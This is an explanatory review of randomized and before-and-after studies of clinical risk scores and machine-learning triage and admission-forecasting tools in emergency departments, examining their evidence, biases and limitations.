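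Of 4,536 patients treated before the switch, 8.6% died within 30 days, compared with 4.8% of the 2,312 treated afterward. Part of the drop came from a change in the patients, who were younger after the switch (median age 63 instead of 68) and less likely to have heart, lung or kidney disease. Based on such differences, the researchers' model predicted a fall from 7.8% to 6.4%, which accounts for 1.4 of the 3.8 percentage points and leaves 2.4. In the main analysis, which adjusts for severity, the odds of death were 38% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 21% to 51%).

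A slow improvement at all the hospitals could produce the same pattern. Dean and colleagues checked for this by comparing only the six months on either side of each switch, a period in which a slow trend would change little. The odds of death were still 36% lower, although with fewer patients the interval ran from 7% to 56%. A harder problem is that they identified patients after the visit, by their discharge diagnosis and chest images. If the tool changed whom doctors diagnosed with pneumonia, the two groups differ in ways the adjustment may have missed.

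Far more patients went home after the switch. The death rates in this table are adjusted for severity.

| Where patients went | Share before | Share after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 29.2% | 46.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Hospital ward | 57.3% | 47.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Intensive care | 13.5% | 6.1% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

Dean and colleagues conclude that the additional patients went home safely, but the figures support this only loosely. Among patients sent home, deaths rose slightly and hospital admissions within a week rose from 5.2% to 6.1%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the confidence interval for deaths runs from 28% lower odds to odds 2.7 times as high. The trial showed a benefit for pneumonia patients as a whole, but it was too small to rule out harm to those who went home.

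Deaths fell most among patients who went straight to intensive care, so better advice on discharge can hardly be the main cause. Changes in antibiotic treatment are a more natural explanation, but they were modest. The first dose came about eight minutes sooner, and the share of prescriptions that followed the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%. Either the tool helped in ways that nobody measured, or something else contributed to the drop in deaths.

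Two earlier randomized trials used the Pneumonia Severity Index, the five-class rule that doctors on the 1990s project had built, to help decide who could go home. According to Dean and colleagues, outpatient treatment rose by 18% in one trial and 23% in the other, and mortality did not change in either. Outpatient treatment therefore rose in all three trials, but mortality changed only in the one without random assignment.

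### When doctors did not follow the advice

Clinicians in Utah did not have to open ePNa or accept its recommendations. They used it for 67% of eligible patients overall but for only 36% at the ten smaller rural hospitals. Relias Media's *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia* suggests one reason is that the tool ends with a set of orders for an emergency physician, which did not suit how some sites worked. The trial counted every patient at a hospital that had switched to ePNa, whether or not the doctor had used it. Its results therefore describe what happened when hospitals made ePNa available, which is what another hospital would want to know before buying it.

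Doctors are sometimes right to depart from ePNa's advice. *Electronic pneumonia decision support helps reduce mortality by 38% in community hospitals* (2022), an Intermountain press release carried by Medical Xpress, gives the example of an elderly patient with stage IV cancer. ePNa might recommend intensive care based on the patient's vital signs, while the doctor knows that intensive care is the wrong place for this patient.

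Sending people home against ePNa's advice looks more worrying. After the switch, 24.2% of the patients for whom ePNa recommended (or would have recommended) a ward bed went home instead, up from 15.1%. Of the patients sent home against the recommendation, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of those who went home in line with it. These Utah figures are valuable because they come from patients who were actually at home, unlike the main data set of the 1990s project.

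They don't prove that admission would have saved the others. One of the doctors reviewed 52 of these cases and found that the clinician had used ePNa in only ten, so most were not deliberate overrides. Twenty of the patients had refused admission. Thirty-four had low blood oxygen, and doctors had arranged oxygen at home for 22 of those. No randomized trial has compared home oxygen with admission for pneumonia. Dean and colleagues suggest showing patients who refuse admission the tool's estimate of their risk, which seems sensible, since otherwise only the doctor sees it.

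### A heart-failure score with a clinic attached

In acute heart failure, the heart suddenly pumps too weakly and fluid builds up, often in the lungs. Doctors admit many of these patients because they are unsure of the risk and can't arrange a quick follow-up visit. According to HCPLive, a medical news site, doctors mistakenly send some high-risk patients home and admit some lower-risk patients who don't need a hospital bed.

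Douglas Lee of the University of Toronto led the COACH trial, which tested a remedy at ten hospitals in Ontario. It was also a stepped-wedge trial, but this one randomized when each hospital switched to the intervention. Healio's *Point-of-care risk tool in ED, rapid outpatient follow-up improves acute HF outcomes* (2022) describes the intervention's two parts. Doctors used a validated score, the Emergency Heart Failure Mortality Risk Grade, to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days. Low-risk patients were then to leave within three days and receive standardized care at a rapid follow-up clinic, while high-risk patients were to stay in the hospital.

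The main outcome was death from any cause or a hospital stay for a cardiovascular problem. Within 30 days, it occurred in 430 of 2,972 patients (14.5%) under usual care and in 301 of 2,480 (12.1%) after the switch, or about 23 fewer patients per thousand. After adjustment, the rate was 12% lower (confidence interval 1% to 22%), a modest but credible benefit. By 20 months, the figures were 56.2% and 54.4%, and the adjusted rate was 5% lower. More than half of the patients in both groups had died or returned to the hospital by then, so better decisions in the emergency department did little to change the course of the disease.

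Patients who leave early are at greatest risk before a clinician sees them again. Fewer than six low- or intermediate-risk patients died or entered a hospital for any reason between discharge and their first clinic visit within 30 days. This may be the trial's most reassuring result for a discharge model, but it depends on patients having a clinic visit soon enough after discharge.

In COACH, the visible effect of the score was to keep more high-risk patients in the hospital. Under usual care, 27% of high-risk patients left early, compared with 19% after the switch to the score, according to Latifi, a hospitalist at Johns Hopkins. Low-risk patients left early about equally often in both phases, so if they gained anything, it probably came from the clinic. These results suggest that COACH does not prove a score can safely free up beds.

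Latifi notes that it is unclear whether the score or the clinic drove COACH's results, and 2 Minute Medicine, which summarizes medical studies, lists the lack of separate tests as a limit on how far the results generalize. A trial could have separated the two effects by giving some hospitals only the score and others only the clinic, but it would have needed many more hospitals. The evidence therefore applies to the score and clinic used together. The relevant risk at discharge is that of a patient at home with a clinic appointment in the next few days. A hospital that adopts the score without the clinic is basing its decision on a different risk, which COACH did not measure.

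The 19% of high-risk patients who still left early also show that doctors were free to overrule the score. The trial measured the benefit of a score used in this way, and the effect might have been larger or smaller if doctors had followed it more strictly.

### Randomized trials of machine-learning scores

None of this is evidence for a complex model that does the same job. *Use of Machine Learning to Develop a Risk-Stratification Tool* describes a heart-failure model trained on the records of 21 emergency departments. It predicts death and other serious events within 30 days, and it may well rank patients by risk better than the Ontario score. But a doctor can see why a score with a handful of inputs is high, and can notice when one of the inputs is wrong. A model with hundreds of inputs may have learned something like the asthma rule, and a trial of a different model wouldn't show whether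 it had. Doctors may also respond differently to a number they can't check. Each of these models needs its own trial, and such trials are rare.

One of the few trials took place in Maastricht in the Netherlands. Van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024) describe its model, RISKINDEX, in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*. RISKINDEX predicts death within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests. It had reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals. In the trial, a computer randomly assigned each patient to a group whose doctors saw the score or to one whose doctors did not. The doctors first examined the patient, made a plan and answered questions such as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. Doctors in the first group saw the score only after that, next to the average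 risk for someone of the same age and sex.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results for 1,303 patients. RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84, lower than in the earlier tests but better than the doctors' own judgment, which scored between 0.73 and 0.76 depending on the question. Doctors changed their plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each.

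The equal number of deaths doesn't show whether acting on the score would be safe, because almost nobody acted on it. This was despite the score being higher than doctors expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%. The study's design may partly explain this, since people are reluctant to revise a plan they have just made. Another possible reason is that a high risk of death doesn't indicate what a doctor should do, especially for a frail patient whose poor outlook everyone already knows. The bleeding model is more promising in this respect because it predicts whether a patient will need something that only a hospital can provide.

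Other trials show that a machine-learning warning can change care. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read each electrocardiogram and sent the doctor a message if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. Mistaken advice to discharge a patient does more damage than a mistaken warning of this kind, because discharge takes care away and the warning can only add it.

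*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in Sweden one step earlier, when two or more callers are waiting for one ambulance. The model has 2,367 inputs, most of them words from the dispatchers' notes and answers to scripted questions. In a random half of these situations, the dispatcher saw which caller the model rated most urgent before choosing. The researchers then checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured later. It had in 68.3% of situations with the model and 62.5% without it. Sending the ambulance at random would have picked that patient 55.7% of the time.

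The gain is small and uncertain. Its p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues say that using a different random seed when filling in missing vital signs could make the result nonsignificant. Dispatchers may also have repeated some requests when the computer did not show them a recommendation. The trial measured vital signs, so we can't tell from it whether anyone lived longer.

Still, the dispatchers paid more attention to the model than the Maastricht doctors did. They sent the ambulance to its top-rated caller 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't see the rating. The rating was directly relevant to the choice they were making, and they saw it before they had decided. The researchers estimate that if the dispatchers had followed the model every time, the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases, so on average their overrides made the choice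 slightly worse.

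## An AI triage tool for nurses in three emergency departments

TriageGO gives triage nurses the same kind of advice that the Swedish dispatchers saw before choosing and usually followed. Hospitals have tried TriageGO on far more patients than the Swedish model. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) compared 174,648 visits before and after three emergency departments in the northeastern United States adopted the tool. By comparison, the largest study in the review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* had 22,272 patients. With TriageGO, nurses recognized more of the patients who went on to need critical care, and visits became shorter. But the study was not randomized, so the seasons and the pandemic could explain part of the improvement.

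### From the nurse's entries to a level

TriageGO grew out of a system called e-triage. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, Scott Levin's team built it because nurses who use the ESI vary widely in the levels they assign and put so many patients in level 3. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* reports that several Johns Hopkins hospitals have since replaced their ESI process with a nurse's assessment plus software that recommends a level.

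Levin and colleagues describe this tool, which suggests a triage level based on a patient's risks of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. It uses basic details such as age, main complaint and active medical problems, along with five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. Emergency surgery here means any operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the disposition decision.

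The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) identifies the method as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each department has its own models. Developers can adapt such algorithms to a department's patients, resources and "operational objectives", as ACEP Now puts it.

For patients whose risks are too low for level 1 or 2, TriageGO assigns one of the other levels based on the probability of admission, whereas a nurse using the ESI handbook counts the resources the patient will need. For example, a 25-year-old with belly pain and normal vital signs might need blood tests and a scan before going home. These count as two resources, so the handbook puts the patient at level 3, but TriageGO could assign level 4 because admission is unlikely. Some of the fall in level 3 assignments therefore results from this difference in method, whether or not nurses get better at judging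 urgency.

The software gives its reasons in plain words, which it derives from Shapley values. These divide a prediction among its inputs:

value of an input = average, over all orders, of (estimate with the input and those before it − estimate with only those before it)

Suppose the average patient has a 3% risk of needing critical care. Low oxygen saturation alone would raise the estimate to 9%, an age of 80 alone would raise it to 5%, and both together would raise it to 15%. Low oxygen adds 6 percentage points if it is considered before age and 10 if after, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. Age adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The values sum to 12 points, the difference between 3% and 15%. The nurse would read that low oxygen was the main reason for the higher risk.

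Such reasons help a nurse notice a mistyped vital sign. They help less when the model has learned a pattern from flawed records, because the nurse can see which inputs changed the estimate but not why similar patients had those outcomes. The asthma problem of the 1990s is smaller here, since a patient who survives thanks to intensive care still counts as a critical-care case. The admission model is more vulnerable to flawed records because it learns from doctors' past decisions. Jeremiah Hinson, who helped evaluate TriageGO, told ED Management that an algorithm trained on decisions that favored one racial group can be expected to make similarly biased ones. Gaps in the records may also matter, since a patient with no earlier visits may have an empty list of medical problems and look healthier than they are. Teeple, Smith and colleagues examine this kind of problem in a triage model in *Exploring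 the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*.

After reading the tool's suggestion, the nurse records whether they agree and assigns a triage level. The nurse's freedom to overrule the tool is relevant to whether US law treats such software as a medical device.

### What changed after the launch

Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before the launch at each department with the 180 days after. A patient counts as recognized here if the nurse assigned level 1 or 2.

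| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients recognized | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients recognized | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses recognized 43 more than before and still missed 169. The gain is more impressive because the share of patients assigned to levels 1 and 2 fell at the same time. If nurses had only become more cautious, they would have caught more critical cases by putting more patients in those levels. Either the nurses got better at distinguishing critical patients from others, or the patients who arrived were easier to distinguish.

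Nurses did not get better at recognizing patients who needed emergency surgery. They missed about three in five of these patients in both periods, and the small drop in recognition could be chance (P = 0.16). One likely reason for the misses is that someone with early appendicitis can have normal vital signs, and the scan that reveals the problem comes after triage. Some of these patients can safely wait an hour or two, so missing one is often less serious than missing a patient who needs critical care. Still, a hospital shouldn't rely on TriageGO to identify patients who need emergency surgery.

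### How much of the change came from the tool

The first department started using TriageGO on May 19, 2021, and the last on April 4, 2023. At the first, the 180 days before the start date ran from late November to mid-May, and the 180 days after ran from mid-May to mid-November. At the last, the "before" period ran from October to early April and the "after" period from April to the start of October. Both departments therefore compared a winter with a summer, so staggering the rollout did not help to cancel out seasonal effects between them, as it normally would. Winter brings respiratory infections and full wards, which lengthen visits regardless of the software. The first department's "before" period also included the Covid winter of 2020–21, when many people with minor complaints stayed away from hospitals.

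The visit counts fit this explanation. Nurses put almost the same number of patients in levels 1 and 2 in both periods, 22,769 before and 22,721 after. Levels 4 and 5 grew by 12,366 patients, while total visits grew by 7,840. If all the additional visits were by people any nurse would have put in level 4 or 5, they would account for 63% of the growth in those levels. The real share is probably smaller, but the published totals don't show how many patients the tool moved down and how many were never very ill.

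After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to TriageGO. Long visits shortened the most. The 75th percentile of length of stay fell from 554 minutes before the launch to 496 after it, while the 25th percentile fell only from 182 to 173. If fast-track care for mild cases had produced most of the gain, short visits should have shortened more. Patients who stay for eight or nine hours are often waiting for an inpatient bed, and triage does little to shorten that wait. A milder mix of patients would also shorten the longest stays.

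The number of visits in which the patient stayed until disposition rose by 9.6%, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Levin and colleagues credit the tool with making room for the extra patients. But in their economic model, a 5% gain in efficiency makes room for about 5% more patients, so roughly half of the increase in visits must have another cause.

They estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, but by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Both figures count all the extra visits. They acknowledge that any unmeasured confounding in the original evaluation would also distort these estimates.

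The company that sells TriageGO funded the evaluation and employed some of the authors. The later economic study by Levin and colleagues lists four of its eight authors as employees of Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer, which belong to the same corporate group. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the work, though they don't make the numbers wrong. The rollout also offered a better comparison. The last department didn't get the tool until 2023, so the evaluation could have used it to show what happened in 2021 at a hospital that hadn't switched, as the Utah pneumonia trial did with its late sites.

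### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, and those who rarely agreed always did worse. This pattern does not by itself show that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

However, the study did not assign nurses to agree or disagree with the tool, and skilled nurses would agree with it more often even if they never saw its output. Suppose the tool correctly classifies 80% of patients as urgent or not urgent, and nurses judge independently of it. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with the tool on 74% of patients (0.8 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.1 when both are wrong). A nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on 56%.

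The researchers recognize this, writing that the first group may have had "greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*). Telling a weak nurse to accept more suggestions might still help, because that nurse's overrides probably make the triage levels worse on average. But it could do harm to tell a strong nurse the same, because a nurse who accepted every suggestion would only perform as well as the tool, which the strong nurses already outperformed. A hospital could test the effect by showing the suggestion for a random half of patients, as the Swedish dispatch trial did.

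How a hospital introduces a tool also affects agreement. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts uses a different product, KATE AI, which also suggests an ESI level. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that experienced nurses worried about errors and liability, and that managers assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the software. This promise is sensible because nurses who expect blame for every override will stop overriding the software.

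In the first weeks at UMass, a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. A manager recalls that this convinced the nurses of the tool's value. One case is weak evidence of how often the software is right, and it could make nurses trust the software too much. The manager also says the accuracy of ESI levels rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, but the hospital was running other improvement projects at the same time. Experiments on automation bias, in which researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, are a better test of whether nurses can catch the software's mistakes.

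### Whether the lower levels were safe

Nurses put 32,300 patients in levels 4 and 5 after the launch, up from 19,934. A less urgent level means a longer wait. The level also influences which kind of room patients get and whether they see a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, according to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the federal health research agency AHRQ. Many low-acuity patients go to fast-track areas, some of which have no beds.

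The main evidence that this was safe is that fewer than 4% of low-acuity patients were admitted, both before and after the tool was introduced. But the low-acuity group grew, so at a constant rate of 4%, admissions from this group would have risen from about 800 to about 1,290. Most of these patients probably came to no harm, but nobody reported how long they waited or whether the wait mattered.

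An admission rate also misses the patients a hospital should worry about most. If staff rate someone with a heart attack as level 4 and send them home, this measure counts the case as a success, even if the patient dies that night. The level may also affect the admission decision, since a doctor in the fast-track area might expect mild illness and look less carefully for anything else. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after the emergency visit. To find these harms, a hospital would have to count return visits, deaths within a week or a month, and treatment delays for patients rated low-acuity who turned out to be seriously ill.

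Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, an announcement of a presentation by some of the researchers, is much less cautious. It advertises "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients, but that figure is the relative fall in the share of patients in level 3. The study didn't track individual patients from an old level to a new one, so it doesn't show how many the tool reclassified or how many of those changes were safe.

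### What other triage studies add

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 27 studies. Its pooled AUC of 0.874 comes from four of them, dating from 2018 to 2021. In each of the four, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.120 higher. The results varied so much that a model in a new setting could plausibly have an AUC anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. These findings support the idea that software can rank patients well on arrival, but a hospital still has to measure how well its own model performs.

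The quality of the research is a bigger worry. Ashour and colleagues rated only one of 14 prediction studies at low risk of bias. Six were at high risk and seven were unclear, mostly because of their data analysis. Calibration was also poorly reported, and many studies didn't test their models on patients from elsewhere. The review includes one randomized trial, which tested telephone triage by general practices and didn't involve machine learning.

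TriageGO is especially hard to validate externally because each department gets its own models. Good results at three departments support the method of building the models, but a fourth department would use a model that nobody has tested yet. Taylor and colleagues favor local models over a single model for every hospital. Local models may well predict better, but each hospital must then repeat the safety tests.

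The review does not include the Taylor evaluation, but it assesses a companion study of the same rollout, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). Drawing partly on that study, Ashour and colleagues project that the tool could reduce missed critical illness among some racial and ethnic minorities and among patients with limited English. That would matter a great deal because Black patients in California are under-triaged at a higher rate. But they rate the companion study at serious risk of bias because, like the Taylor evaluation, it compares periods before and after the launch without a control group.

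The review projects fewer missed critical illnesses and more false alarms, which works out to between one and ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Most hospitals would accept that ratio. However, when a study did not report how common critical illness was, the reviewers typically assumed that it affected 5 to 10% of patients. If only 2% of a department's patients become critically ill, the same improvement in sensitivity would prevent less than half as many misses, while the number of false alarms would hardly change. The three TriageGO departments appear to have done better than the projection, with fewer misses and a smaller share of patients in the urgent levels. The tool may be unusually good, or a change in the patients may have made it look good.

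### The study that linked AI triage to fewer deaths

Boğa (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, a study at a public hospital in Istanbul. The study compared Infermedica, a commercial tool that asks about symptoms and suggests an urgency level, with the ESI and the Manchester Triage System. Each was used for 6,000 adults over 23 days in 2024. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Average waits for a doctor were 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with Manchester.

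The paper describes the patients as randomized but also calls the study observational, and the groups do not look randomly assigned. Boğa sorted patients into good, moderate and poor condition using the same clinical criteria for all three systems, including vital signs on arrival. In the Manchester group, 20.0% were in poor condition, compared with 9.9% in the Infermedica group. With 6,000 patients per group, that difference is too large to be due to chance. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which alone could explain more deaths in that group, or the triage system influenced how staff recorded their condition. The analysis adjusted for vital signs and other illnesses, but also for triage category, which is assigned using the system being tested.

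The implied number of deaths is also hard to believe. A confidence interval that narrow requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group, so about one in 16 Manchester patients would have died before leaving the emergency department. Yet the study excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. The paper's counts of complications, 265 and 615, give an odds ratio of 0.40, close to the one reported for deaths. The odds ratios in the comparison with the ESI are also close (0.60 for complications, 0.61 for deaths). The published mortality result may therefore describe complications instead.

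The evidence for fewer triage errors is no stronger. Two doctors reviewed 300 charts from each group, and the reported error rates were 0.93% for Infermedica and 2.70% for Manchester, or about three charts and eight. Boğa scales these up to 57 and 162 errors among 6,000 patients and reports the difference as highly significant, but the difference between three and eight errors in the reviewed charts could easily be chance.

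## Nurses and a model forecast admissions at six New York hospitals

TriageGO sorts less urgent patients by their probability of admission, which is a forecast of what doctors will decide. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared such a forecast with the judgment of triage nurses at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The model predicted admissions somewhat better than the nurses did. A hospital could use such forecasts to get beds ready early. They are much less suitable for advice about an individual patient, because the model predicts what doctors will decide even when they are wrong.

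### A yes or no at the end of triage

Mount Sinai has seven hospitals, according to its announcement *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions*, but the paper's data come from six emergency departments with about 500,000 visits a year. In September and October 2024, triage nurses there had to record, yes or no, whether they expected each adult to be admitted. The 574 nurses recorded predictions for 46,912 of 53,755 visits. The paper does not describe the other 13%. If nurses mostly skipped the question when the department was busy, the comparison between nurses and the model leaves out the hours when a forecast would be most useful.

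The model averages two predictions. A gradient-boosting model, the same type as the stomach-bleeding model, makes one from the patient's age, sex, race, vital signs, main complaint, past diagnoses, earlier visits and hospital stays, and the ESI level the nurse assigned. Bio-Clinical BERT, a language model for medical text, makes the other from the nurse's triage notes. The researchers trained both on visits from 2019 to 2023. The averaged prediction had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 and 0.862 for the two separate predictions.

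| Forecast | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Admissions found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | about 5,910 | about 5,400 | 52.2% |
| Model, threshold 0.30 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 6,455 | 4,195 | 60.6% |
| Model, threshold 0.50 | 86.7% | 45.3% | 4,137 | 1,230 | 77.1% |
| Model, threshold 0.70 | 84.1% | 21.2% | 1,938 | 255 | 88.4% |

Doctors admitted 9,123 of these patients (19.4%), so predicting "no admission" for every patient would have been right 80.6% of the time. The nurses' overall accuracy was little better, even though they identified nearly two-thirds of the admissions. The best evidence for the model is that, at a threshold of 0.30, it correctly predicted about 540 more admissions than the nurses did and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms.

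Some of the nurses' false alarms may occur because Mount Sinai does not count observation in the emergency department as admission. A nurse who correctly expected a patient to stay overnight would therefore be counted as wrong if the patient spent that night in observation.

Adding the nurses' forecasts to the model lowered its accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 86.2%. This is only weak evidence that the nurses knew nothing the model had missed. As Nover and colleagues describe the method, the two forecasts were combined by majority vote, with the model's threshold at 0.50, so the result was "admit" only if both predicted admission. A nurse could therefore cancel an admission the model had predicted, but could not add any of the 4,986 admissions, out of 9,123, that the model missed.

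The model's inputs also reflected much of the nurses' judgment before their own predictions were added. Nurses write the triage notes and assign the ESI level, which was among the three strongest single predictors. A fairer test would be to retrain the model with the nurse's prediction as another input and check whether the model's predictions improve.

### Admission is not the same as need

The study scored both nurses and model against doctors' admission decisions, which depend partly on which doctor is working. *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) compared 2,098 doctors in 105 emergency departments for US veterans. For chest pain, doctors at the 90th percentile admitted 56.6% of patients, and those at the 10th percentile in the same department admitted 32.6%. These rates are adjusted for age, triage level, time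 of arrival and room. The doctor accounted for 9.3% of the variation in chest pain admissions, and the ESI level for 4.4%.

The patients of doctors who admitted more were no less likely to die within 30 days or within a year. A larger share of the patients they admitted went home within 24 hours (31.0% against 24.8%). Many of the extra admissions therefore probably saved no lives, though some may have prevented complications that the researchers did not measure. The study is better evidence of needless admissions than of wrongful discharges.

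The number of free beds may affect admissions too. *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors at a Swedish hospital admitted a smaller share of patients when more beds were full. A later study, *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, found that this does not happen everywhere. Social circumstances also influence the decision, since a patient who lives alone may need a bed when someone with the same illness who lives with family does not.

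Admission rates also differ by race. In *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation*, Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) report adjusted rates of 36.0% for White and 30.2% for Black Medicare patients. The adjustment covers diagnoses and chronic illnesses but not vital signs or test results, so the two groups may not have been equally ill. Doctors who admitted an unusually large share of White patients also admitted an unusually large share of Black patients, so the researchers suspect broad causes, such as poor access to primary care, more than individual doctors' bias.

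Suppose two hypothetical groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill, and 300 patients in each group need a hospital bed. Doctors admit 400 patients from group A, including all 300 who need a bed. They admit 200 from group B, all of whom need a bed, and mistakenly send home the other 100 who need one.

A model that predicted every one of these decisions would be 100% accurate, but doctors who followed it would repeat 100 needless admissions in group A and 100 wrongful discharges in group B. A model that correctly identified every patient who needed a bed would be only 90% accurate when measured against the doctors' decisions, because it would disagree with them about those 200 patients, so a hospital that compared the two models on its own records would choose the worse one.

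Removing group membership from the inputs might not help, because other inputs can stand in for it. For example, the Mount Sinai model uses the number of earlier hospital stays, and Group B would have fewer of those because doctors had admitted fewer of its members. The outcome being predicted here is itself a decision about care, whereas in treatment confounding, care changes the outcome.

Researchers also define admission in different ways. Nover and colleagues cite a review in which counting observation and short stays as admissions raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at two Montreal hospitals, with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers left out 16% of otherwise valid visits, including those of patients who died, transferred elsewhere or left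 before seeing a doctor. Nobody at triage knows which patients these will be, so a live model would have to make forecasts for them too. The model's performance remained similar when the researchers tried other definitions.

### Beds for the whole department

A bed manager needs to know how many patients doctors will admit, rightly or wrongly. In the invented example, a forecast of 600 beds would be exactly right. Random errors about individual patients also partly cancel. If patient i has a probability pᵢ of admission, and the patients are independent of one another, then:

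expected admissions = Σ pᵢ

standard deviation = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If 40 patients each have a 20% probability of admission, the expected number of admissions is 8 and the standard deviation is about 2.5, or roughly 30% of the forecast. For 400 such patients, the expected number is 80 and the standard deviation is 8, or 10% of the forecast. With only one patient, errors cannot cancel out, because the doctor either admits the patient or does not.

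Calibration also matters when adding up probabilities to forecast beds, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Judging by the counts in the paper, the Mount Sinai model gave 1,817 patients a probability of admission between 50% and 60%, and doctors admitted 65% of them. It gave 1,357 patients a probability between 60% and 70%, and doctors admitted 75% of them. On a day with many patients in these ranges, the total would underestimate the number of beds needed.

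*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, in use by 2022 at University College London Hospitals, that emailed forecasts to bed planners four times a day. Twelve models, each for a different length of time already spent in the emergency department, estimated patients' probabilities of admission. The software combined these probabilities, allowed for the time admissions usually took, and added an estimate for patients who had yet to arrive.

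In a test on pre-pandemic data, the forecast made at 4 p.m. for the next eight hours was wrong by an average of 4.0 admissions. The usual method, a six-week rolling average, was wrong by 6.5. The forecast's advantage shrank during the pandemic, when its average error was 4.2 admissions and the usual method's was 4.9.

The number of consultations with inpatient specialists was one of the most important inputs in all 12 models. This is sensible for forecasting bed demand, because doctors often call a specialist when they expect to admit someone. Using the forecast to advise those doctors on whether to admit the patient would be circular, because it would partly reflect their own opinion.

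In late 2020 the London hospital opened a same-day care service to avoid unnecessary admissions. A patient who needed the same treatment as before could now have a lower chance of admission, because the hospital had another way to provide it. The researchers retrained the live models on data from November 2020 onward.

Newer work uses forecasts to request beds. Hospitals usually request a bed only after a doctor has decided to admit a patient, who then waits in the emergency department (called boarding). Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, simulated a department that estimates its total admissions every hour and requests beds in advance. Average boarding time fell from 248 minutes to between 77 and 179, depending on how long managers would let prepared beds stand empty. Even a simple rule, which requested the expected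 number of admissions minus the beds already requested, cut boarding to 96 minutes and left beds empty for an average of 35 minutes.

The simulation achieved this with a very crude predictor, which sorted patients into two groups with admission probabilities of 8.5% and 57.7%. Reserving beds for individual patients would require much more accurate predictions. With the Mount Sinai model at a threshold of 0.30, about four in ten reservations would be for someone who then went home. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would reduce that to about one in nine, but the hospital would have reserved beds for only 21% of the patients it admitted.

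Cheng and colleagues mostly assume that any admitted patient can use any bed. In the hospital group they worked with, general medicine took 16% to 70% of emergency admissions, depending on the hospital. When they let only 70% of patients use the shared beds, total stays in the emergency department still fell by 15 to 55 minutes, compared with 26 to 65 minutes in the main simulation.

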